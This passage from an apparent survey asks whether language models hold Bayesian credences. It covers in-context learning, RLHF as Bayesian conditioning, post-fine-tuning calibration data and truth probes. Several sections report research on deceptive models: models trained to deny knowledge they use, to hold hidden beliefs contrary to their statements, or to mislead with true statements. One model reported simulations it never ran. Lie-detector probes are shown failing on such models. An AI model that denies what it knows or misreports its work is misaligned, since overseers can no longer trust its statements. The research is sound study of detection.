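Prompts don't look like the documents a model is trained on. A biography might go from a name to a nationality and then an occupation, while a prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" before "Marie Curie was". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most probable answer still becomes the best one as the number of examples grows, provided each example adds more information about the shared concept than the unusual format removes. The prior has to give the right concept some weight, but its exact shape doesn't affect the limit. In-context learning that succeeds with many examples therefore reveals little about the prior.

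They also trained small networks on artificial documents generated in this way. The networks learned in context, and removing the hidden concepts from the data showed that this learning depended on them. Larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones, even at the same training loss. This is direct evidence that the training loss doesn't fix a network's behaviour on prompts unlike its training text.

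*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion by testing for the martingale property. If a Bayesian treats observations as exchangeable, imagining further data should not change their prediction on average. In the coin example, after one head, both priors give 0.625 for heads on the second toss. If the network generates the second toss itself, its probability for heads on the third toss should become 0.7 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. The average is still 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625.

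Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian by giving models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of observations and having them generate more. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common when the models generated 100. Most of the models also failed when the data came from a normal distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on synthetic patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

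The failures rule out a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable, the kind Falck and colleagues set out to test, but not one who expects order to matter. The hidden concepts in Xie and colleagues' theory generate text whose order matters, so even their ideal predictor need not pass the tests. A base model might likewise have learned that people who write down "random" coin tosses tend to alternate between heads and tails.

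Passing the test wouldn't reveal the prior either. Falck and colleagues note that in one of their coin experiments, the range of acceptable results was practically the same for a flat prior as for one with a mean of about 0.08. They also point out that the distribution over a coin's bias is identifiable from longer generated sequences but not from predictions of a single next toss.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models aren't exactly exchangeable and measure how much more log loss they incur than a Bayesian predictor. Given 256 coin tosses, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version, after the researchers mixed 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions. A model can therefore be sensitive to order with only a small increase in log loss.

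After 256 tosses, almost any sensible prior gives nearly the same prediction. Predictions from the Beta(1.5, 1.5) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors differ by less than 0.004, however the tosses came out. Small samples are more informative, and on these Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that uses the observed frequencies, which gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet. They also compared the models with a rule that adds one to each count, which they class as frequentist. For coins, that rule gives exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian with a flat prior, so no output could show which of the two a network was using.

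Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one sequence, with its earlier answers in context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. A model that merely repeated its earlier answers in proportion to their frequency would also have a steady average. The drift also means that the model's credence could be either the probabilities it gives at first or the ones it settles on.

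The newest results, from October 2026, show how much written reasoning helps. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from up to six experiments, using a prior and likelihoods stated in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models that updated poorly ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with written reasoning alone, sometimes reporting the results of simulations it hadn't run, but it came close to the ideal once it could run code. Because the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods, these successes show that the models can calculate a posterior when asked, but not which priors they would use on their own.

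## How fine-tuning mixes learned probabilities with rewarded preferences

Developers make an assistant by training a base model further towards a different goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses the way those people would. The developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. If the resulting assistant answers "yes" half the time, the base model may already have given "yes" that probability, or training on the reward may have changed the probability to one half.

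### Reward with a penalty for moving away

If reward were the only goal, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring response to each prompt every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(y) is the new probability of response y, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the size of the penalty.

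The optimum has a simple form, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

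*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This is clearest when the reward rules out some responses completely and treats the rest alike. The optimum is then the starting model's distribution conditional on the response being acceptable. Sampling from the starting model repeatedly until a response is acceptable gives the same distribution.

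However, this prior is over texts, and the "evidence" is the assumption that the text is good according to the reward. A reward for cheerful answers would count as evidence in this sense, though it doesn't measure whether the answers are true.

### Two routes to the same answer

For a yes-or-no question, the formula becomes

final log-odds of yes = starting log-odds of yes + [r(yes) − r(no)]/β

Suppose a base model says "yes" with probability 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and the reward for "yes" is β · ln 4 higher than for "no". Fine-tuning multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 0.5. A second base model that starts at 0.5 and gets the same reward for both answers also ends at 0.5.

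The outputs of the two assistants are identical, so they can't reveal whether training changed a credence or a preference for an answer. Asking more questions doesn't help if the reward can differ between prompts. For any other starting model π₀′ that allows the same responses, the reward

r′(y) = r(y) + β · log[π₀(y)/π₀′(y)]

leads to exactly the same final distribution. The trade-off has the same form as the one between prior and loss in the screening example, where only the product mattered.

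### What the base model adds

The tie breaks if the researcher can also query the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearrange the formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

where x is the prompt. In the first case, the probability of "yes" rose by a factor of 2.5 and that of "no" fell to 0.625 of its old value. The difference between the two log-ratios is ln 4, so the reward advantage is β · ln 4. In the second case neither probability changed, and the advantage is zero.

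The last term is unknown but is the same for every response to a prompt. Rewards of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" therefore lead to the same model as rewards of 101 and 100. The researcher can recover the difference in reward between two answers to the same question, but not whether "yes" earned a higher reward on one question than on another.

The researcher also has to know β. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the implied reward advantage is 0.14 when β is 0.1 and 0.69 when β is 0.5. The researcher also needs the right model as π₀. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of good responses, then train the final model with a penalty for moving away from that intermediate model. If the probability of "yes" is 0.2 in the base model, 0.4 in the intermediate model and 0.5 in the final one, the true reward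 advantage is β · ln 1.5. A researcher who had only the base model would infer β · ln 4, more than three times as much.

Finally, the formula recovers the true advantage only if training reached the optimum. If training stopped when the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.2 to only 0.35, the formula would give just over half of the true advantage. This error can't be detected from the log-ratio, because any final distribution is optimal for the reward calculated from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. A model stopped this way may be far from the optimum for any β its developers wrote down.

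The formula also applies to whole responses, but researchers often look only at the answer. Suppose the reward favours politeness and ignores whether the answer is "yes" or "no". If all the base model's "yes" responses are polite but only a tenth of its "no" responses are, a reward that multiplies the weight of polite responses by 6 would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.5. The log-ratio would then be higher for "yes" than for "no", even though nobody intended to reward "yes".

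### Why the recovered reward is not a pure preference

Even when all the conditions hold, the recovered reward can contain a belief. Take a set of questions that a network can't tell apart, each with possible answers A and B. A is correct for 70 per cent of them, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.7. Developers now reward correct answers with 1 point and wrong ones with 0. The expected reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so with β = 0.1 the final odds of A are

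(0.7/0.3) · exp(0.4/0.1) ≈ 127

The fine-tuned model answers A more than 99 per cent of the time, though A is still correct only 70 per cent of the time. An agent whose credence in A had stayed at 0.7 would give the same outputs, because A is the better bet. The outputs therefore don't establish that the model is badly overconfident, as a researcher who read the output probability as a credence would conclude.

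Comparing the model with its base gives a reward advantage of 0.4 for A, which is the value of a correct answer multiplied by the difference between the probabilities that A and the other answer are correct. A reward of 0.4 for saying A, whether or not it is true, would give the same result. A researcher who knows that graders gave 1 point for a correct answer can convert the 0.4 back into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Without that knowledge, the researcher cannot separate belief from utility.

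The formula also does not describe what happened inside the network. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of answering "yes" from 0.2 to 0.5. One network might keep an internal estimate of 0.2 that "yes" is true and add a tendency to agree. Another might have learned from the graders' scores that "yes" is true more often than it had estimated. The log-ratio and the recovered reward are the same in both cases, although only the second network's estimate changed.

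### Calibration before and after

The example suggests that reward training should often damage calibration. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives an early and much-cited case, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

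In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the change in six newer open-weight models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four options. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), they grouped these probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An ECE of 0.06 means an average gap of 6 percentage points. They tested the fine-tuned models both with the same plain prompt as the base models and in the chat format that assistants normally use.

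| Model | ECE, base | ECE, fine-tuned, plain prompt | ECE, fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in every model, although average accuracy rose from 68 to 73 per cent. The loss of calibration ranged from about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Most of it appeared even with the plain prompt, so the chat format isn't the main cause.

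The fine-tuned models were still worse calibrated than the base models when asked for their confidence in words or numbers. This is to be expected if fine-tuning also rewards the way a model talks about its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Under the formula, rewarding "95 per cent" over "70 per cent" raises the elicited probability even if nothing else changes.

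They also found that fine-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own response than when the user supplied it, which they call an ownership bias. The average difference was 16 percentage points when they measured the probability of the word "true", and 27 when the models chose from a verbal scale. Some of this bias might be a reasonable inference, since answers that the models choose for themselves are right about 73 per cent of the time, whereas the experiment presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, and only a quarter of them were correct. Either way, a researcher measuring a model's credence in an answer will get a different number depending on whose answer it appears to be.

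These comparisons treat fine-tuning as one step, but it usually combines supervised training on example responses with preference or reward training. Supervised training uses cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, so in theory it should harm calibration less. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum as RLHF but learns directly from the compared pairs, was much worse.

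In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Olmo2 on trivia questions and found that every stage of fine-tuning, including the supervised one, damaged calibration. Their result may differ from that of Nakkiran and colleagues because the two groups measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many responses and counted how often the same answer came up, whereas Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in one response. That average can rise because the model's wording has become more uniform, even if its confidence in the answer has not increased. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also reports substantial changes after supervised fine-tuning alone, sometimes from one pass through the data to the next, so training with cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration in practice.

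Supervised training can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further supervised training on seven tasks, and on judging its own answers to them, brought the average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034. Reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. The new supervised training could have taught the model when it tends to be right, so the result doesn't show that the model had kept a well-calibrated credence from its earlier training.

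Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that a fine-tuned model's activations still carry much of the information behind its base model's confidence. They trained a linear map to convert the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations into the base model's activations on the same text, then used the base model's output layer to calculate a confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.173 to 0.039, close to the 0.031 they got by having the base model score the answers itself. This doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model uses that information in its own decisions. The base model's confidence also isn't always a good standard, since its ECE was 0.30 on questions from another dataset, SQuAD.

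### When guessing pays

Rewards also affect whether a model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues consider tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

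The effect on a fine-tuned model can be large. Suppose a base model says "I don't know" 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives a guess that has a 0.3 chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and β = 0.1, the optimal fine-tuned model guesses 93 per cent of the time. If wrong answers instead lose 1 point, a guess still has a 0.3 chance of being right, but its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the optimal model guesses about 1 per cent of the time.

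An answer is therefore weak evidence of confidence. It shows at most that the credence was above the model's decision threshold, and right-or-wrong grading pushes that threshold towards zero. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9.

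Their mathematics establishes the best strategy under each scoring rule. The further claim that benchmark scoring is a main reason models guess depends on how developers train and select them. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also traces some errors to pretraining, because facts that appear only once or twice in the training text are hard to learn. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the complaint about scoring to calibration in general, arguing that calibration declines because developers seldom measure it.

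OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

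o4-mini may have been overconfident, or it may have had the same credences as gpt-5-thinking-mini and a lower threshold for answering. Repeating the questions with different stated penalties would help separate the two explanations, provided the models respond to the penalties. In the diagnostic experiments, stated losses often moved the models' decisions too little or too far.

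## Whether probes of hidden states can isolate a model's credences

Two networks can give identical outputs after fine-tuning even if it changed only one network's internal estimate of what is true. Their activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, might still differ, and researchers try to read such estimates from them with probes. Probes often rank statements well by how likely they are to be true, but the probability a probe assigns to a statement depends partly on the examples used to train the probe.

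To train a simple truth probe, the researcher runs labelled statements through the network, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Penguins can fly" (false). For each statement, the researcher records the activation vector **a** at the last word in a chosen layer. The probe turns this vector into a probability:

reading = σ(**w**·**a** + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training the probe adjusts its weights **w** and intercept b to minimise cross-entropy on the labels, while the network's weights stay fixed. The probe takes the activation **a** as input, not the text. It is called linear because **w**·**a** measures how far the activation lies along a single direction.

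### Networks whose correct posterior is known

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Because the researchers had chosen the processes themselves, they could calculate the exact posterior over the hidden states after any sequence. Let η be the row of state probabilities so far, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ contain the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. The new posterior is

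η′ = η·T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η·T⁽ˣ⁾)

One of their examples is a process that repeatedly outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out which of the three comes next.

| Tokens so far | Posterior for what comes next (fixed 0, fixed 1, random bit) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
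| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The three posteriors give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after. A network that discarded the difference would predict later tokens worse, so training should favour keeping it.

The first experiment used a three-state process, and the possible posteriors over its states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the activations for every input sequence and fitted a linear map from activations to posteriors. The map identified a plane within the 64-dimensional activations that closely reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method hadn't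 created the pattern.

In the second experiment, each pair of random bits was followed by a third bit that depended on whether the two differed. This process has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear probe could not recover the posterior well from any single layer, but it could from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered posteriors matched distances between the true posteriors (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

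This is good evidence that training on next-token prediction can give a network an internal posterior. But longer outputs would also have revealed the differences, as the last column of the table shows. The linear map may not help with the harder ties, which remain even with unlimited outputs. In the earlier example of two workshops making coins with the same bias, suppose the first workshop made a share c of those coins. The posterior for the first workshop is always c times the posterior for that bias, so a linear map would fit equally well whether the researcher set c to 0.1 or 0.9. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to represent the posterior for the smallest one.

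They didn't test whether the network uses the posterior it represents to carry out Bayesian updates. They cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly without representing the posterior linearly. A linear probe could therefore miss a posterior that a network uses. In a follow-up, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. All these processes had only three to five states. For natural language, the full posterior would need more dimensions than the activations have, and calculating it for comparison would be intractable.

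### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a language model knows without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. It then looks for a probe whose readings for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise the average of

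[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two readings sum to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

On ten datasets, CCS answered an average of 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs after an adjustment that balanced the two answers. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80 per cent.

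Even when CCS gives the right answers, its readings aren't credences. Suppose a network has a credence of 0.6 that the answer is "yes". Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that training pushes the probe towards 0 and 1 whatever the network's credence.

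*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss doesn't single out truth either. Both terms of the loss are zero if p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h can be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The property the probe finds therefore depends on what is easiest to find in the activations, which need not be what the network knows.

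They then showed that this happens in practice. In one experiment, probes of the language model Chinchilla 70B had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

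A probe may therefore detect a character's beliefs instead of the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the Alice probe might only have detected whether two sentiment words in the prompt matched. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well in all their experiments, so the activations contained information about the right answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B using plain statements and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, where 50 is the minimum possible. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation. In the last layer, its average reading was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, although about half of each group were true.

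### Why labels don't single out truth

Labels rule out some of these mistakes, but a probe trained on them can still learn a property that merely coincides with truth in its training set. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, following Azaria and Mitchell's method. They tested the probes on scientific facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

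| Layer of LLaMA 30B | Accuracy on ordinary facts | Accuracy on negated facts, no negated training set | Accuracy on negated facts, with negated company statements in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the last column, the probes had also trained on the ordinary versions of the facts, yet they did little better than chance. The results below 50 per cent may have occurred because the probes responded to whether the words usually go together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without the "not".

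Better training can address this particular failure. *Truth is universal*, a later reply, reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. But Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, for which "true" nearly always coincides with "commonly believed", "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online". Encoding what people commonly believe helps a base model predict what they write. A probe that detected common belief could score highly in every test and then fail on popular misconceptions or open questions, where researchers most want to know the model's credence.

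### The probe's own prior

Even a probe that responds only to truth brings its own prior. If the probe has the right form and enough training data, its log-odds for an activation **a** are

log[p(**a** | true)/p(**a** | false)] + log[π/(1 − π)]

where π is the share of true statements in its training set. The first term depends on the activations. The second comes entirely from the researcher's choice of statements. It is zero when half the statements are true, and ln 4, or about 1.39, when 80 per cent are true.

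If an activation is equally common among true and false statements, a probe trained on balanced labels outputs 0.5 for it, while a probe trained on 80 per cent true statements outputs 0.8, even though the network and the activation are the same. Each probe can be perfectly calibrated on a new set of statements with the same proportion of true ones as its training set, so such calibration doesn't show which number, if either, is the network's credence.

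In the screening example, this brings back the original ambiguity. Suppose a direction in the activations encodes only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio Λ, and the network flags patients when Λ is above 1. For a patient with Λ = 2, a probe trained on records where 20 per cent of patients are ill outputs 0.33, and a probe trained on records where half are ill outputs 0.67. These are the credences of the two observers that made identical decisions, so which observer the network appears to be depends on the patients the researcher chose for training the probe.

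CCS doesn't use labels in training, but the balance of correct answers still affects it because it subtracts the average activations of the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately. Suppose true texts lie at +1 along some direction and false ones at −1, and "yes" is the right answer to 80 per cent of the questions. The "yes" texts then average 0.6 and the "no" texts −0.6. If both texts for a question lie at 0, subtracting the averages moves the "yes" text to −0.6 and the "no" text to 0.6, so the probe answers "no". Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their datasets.

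Training a probe on correct labels can also hide a network's mistakes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by reversing the advice, but the forecasts don't reveal what the uncle believes. Suppose a network has an internal credence of 0.94 in each of a group of statements, of which only 80 per cent are true. A probe trained on the correct labels will learn to output 0.8, and the network will look well calibrated even if it acts on 0.94. Yamin and colleagues argue that labels add outside information to a probe, which makes its readings harder to interpret as the model's beliefs.

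As with stated probabilities, the ranking of a probe's readings is more robust than their level, because changing the probe's intercept adds the same amount to every reading in log-odds. Most successful tests of probes measure this ranking, or just the number of correct classifications, so they provide little evidence about the level of a credence.

### Models that know more than they say

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can follow the truth when the model's outputs don't. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's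 output agree, and tested them on Bob's, where the two often differ.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent, with an AUROC of about 0.79, between the untruthful level of 0.53 and the truthful level of 0.87. CCS recovered 54 per cent in this harder test. It recovered only 15 per cent when trained, as its designers intended, on all the examples without labels.

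The probes worked best in the middle layers, which suggests that the models worked out the right answer before producing Bob's. They may have done so without believing it, since a model may need to calculate the correct sum in order to judge a sum as Bob does. Other tasks didn't require the correct answer. For example, Bob judged whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words like "not". But the models had also learned to give correct answers for Alice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained to be wrong in every context would still work out the right answer.

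Knowledge can also stay hidden without training of this kind. *Inside-Out* (2025) finds that every language model tested encodes more factual knowledge internally than it expresses, though the gap varies. In the extreme case, a model knows an answer perfectly by the study's measure but is unlikely to give it even once in repeated sampling. An answer's frequency across many samples can therefore seriously understate the model's credence in it.

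However, internal access isn't always the best way to find such knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques were based on writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which needs no access to activations.

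Results for probes are less encouraging in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, June 2026), which studied 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. The models' written reasoning confirmed these beliefs, which also carried over to new tasks. Cooney tested two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the models' reasoning. When ordinary models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the output classifier were much less accurate. The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

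Mallen and colleagues had an easier task because they trained their probes using the same model's truthful answers to the same kind of question. A researcher studying an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know which of its answers are truthful.

A truth probe could also miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some of the three open-source models tested could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false. A probe that correctly read the model's credence in each statement would give a high number and so wouldn't flag the deception.

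### Four conditions for a belief representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, all of which can be met to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires the beliefs read from the network to be mostly true on questions where we expect it to know the answer. If they are credences, they should score well under a proper scoring rule. Probes trained on labels meet this condition reasonably well for simple facts. But the condition is of limited use for finding a mistaken prior, because it favours readings that match the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs for practical reasons and hope to extend the method to false ones later.

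**Coherence** requires the readings to follow the laws of probability, to stay the same when the wording changes, and to cover combinations such as "A and B". Early probes failed on negation, and later ones do better on simple statements. Checking coherence can also reveal part of the label-balance problem. A probe trained on a set in which 80 per cent of the statements are true might read 0.8 for both "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and its negation, although the two readings should sum to one. Pairing every training statement with its negation makes exactly half the statements true and removes this error.

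Coherence can't decide between the two screening observers, however, because reweighting a coherent prior produces another coherent prior.

**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across different subjects. The evidence is mixed. Mallen and colleagues' probes carried over from Alice's prompts to Bob's, but within one type of question. Herrmann and Levinstein cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. The drop in accuracy on Cooney's trained models also counts against a single method that works everywhere.

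**Use** requires the network to rely on the representation to produce its outputs. Researchers test this by changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model to judge statements as true or false, then moved the activations from the "true" side of their direction to the "false" side, or the reverse. If the model's judgements get systematically worse, that is evidence that it uses the direction. The flight-recommendation study did something similar with a model's estimates of users' preferences. Yamin and colleagues present their comparison of stated probabilities and decisions as a version of this condition that needs only outputs.

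*MechELK* (2026) combines such interventions with probing. It locates activations that seem to carry knowledge, partly by copying activations from one run of a model into another, and then uses causal tests to separate knowledge from accidental correlations. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. But finding that a model has the right answer does not show whether its credence in that answer is 0.6 or 0.9.

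Of the four conditions, the evidence best supports accuracy on simple facts. It supports use in a few tasks, and coherence and uniformity only in part. Even a representation that perfectly met the conditions of use, coherence and uniformity could leave the prior undetermined. In the screening example, adding ln 4 along the direction that encodes log Λ would change a patient's encoded Λ from 0.5 to 2. Both observers would then flag the patient instead of clearing them, so the intervention would show that the network uses the direction, but not which credence the direction represents.

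One possible remedy is to fit the probe to stated chances instead of true-or-false labels. The researcher could record activations for prompts that give a 20 per cent chance of rain or a 50 per cent chance of drawing a red ball, then look for the patient whose prompt produces an activation matching the 20 per cent cases. This is the internal counterpart of offering an agent lotteries with known probabilities. It would work only if the network adopted the stated chances and encoded them in the same way as its credences about patients. It therefore depends on uniformity, which is among the assumptions with the weakest support.

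## Whether outputs express the model's beliefs or a persona's

A credence read from a network's answers or activations may belong to a persona, a character whose manner, knowledge and opinions the network is imitating in text. One prompt may lead the network to imitate a cautious doctor and another a conspiracy theorist, and the two would give different probabilities for the same event. A single prompt can also leave the persona undetermined, so that the network's output probabilities average over several characters.

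### Two ways to answer "yes" 70 per cent of the time

If k stands for a persona and c for the context, the network's probability of answering "yes" is

P(yes | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · P(yes | k, c)

This is the formula that Xie and colleagues used for in-context learning, with personas in place of hidden concepts.

Suppose a researcher asks a network many times whether a patient is ill, and it answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time. The prompt may have brought out one unsure persona that says "yes" at that rate. Or the network may give a weight of 0.7 to a persona that always says "yes" and 0.3 to one that always says "no", in which case 0.7 is not anyone's credence that the patient is ill.

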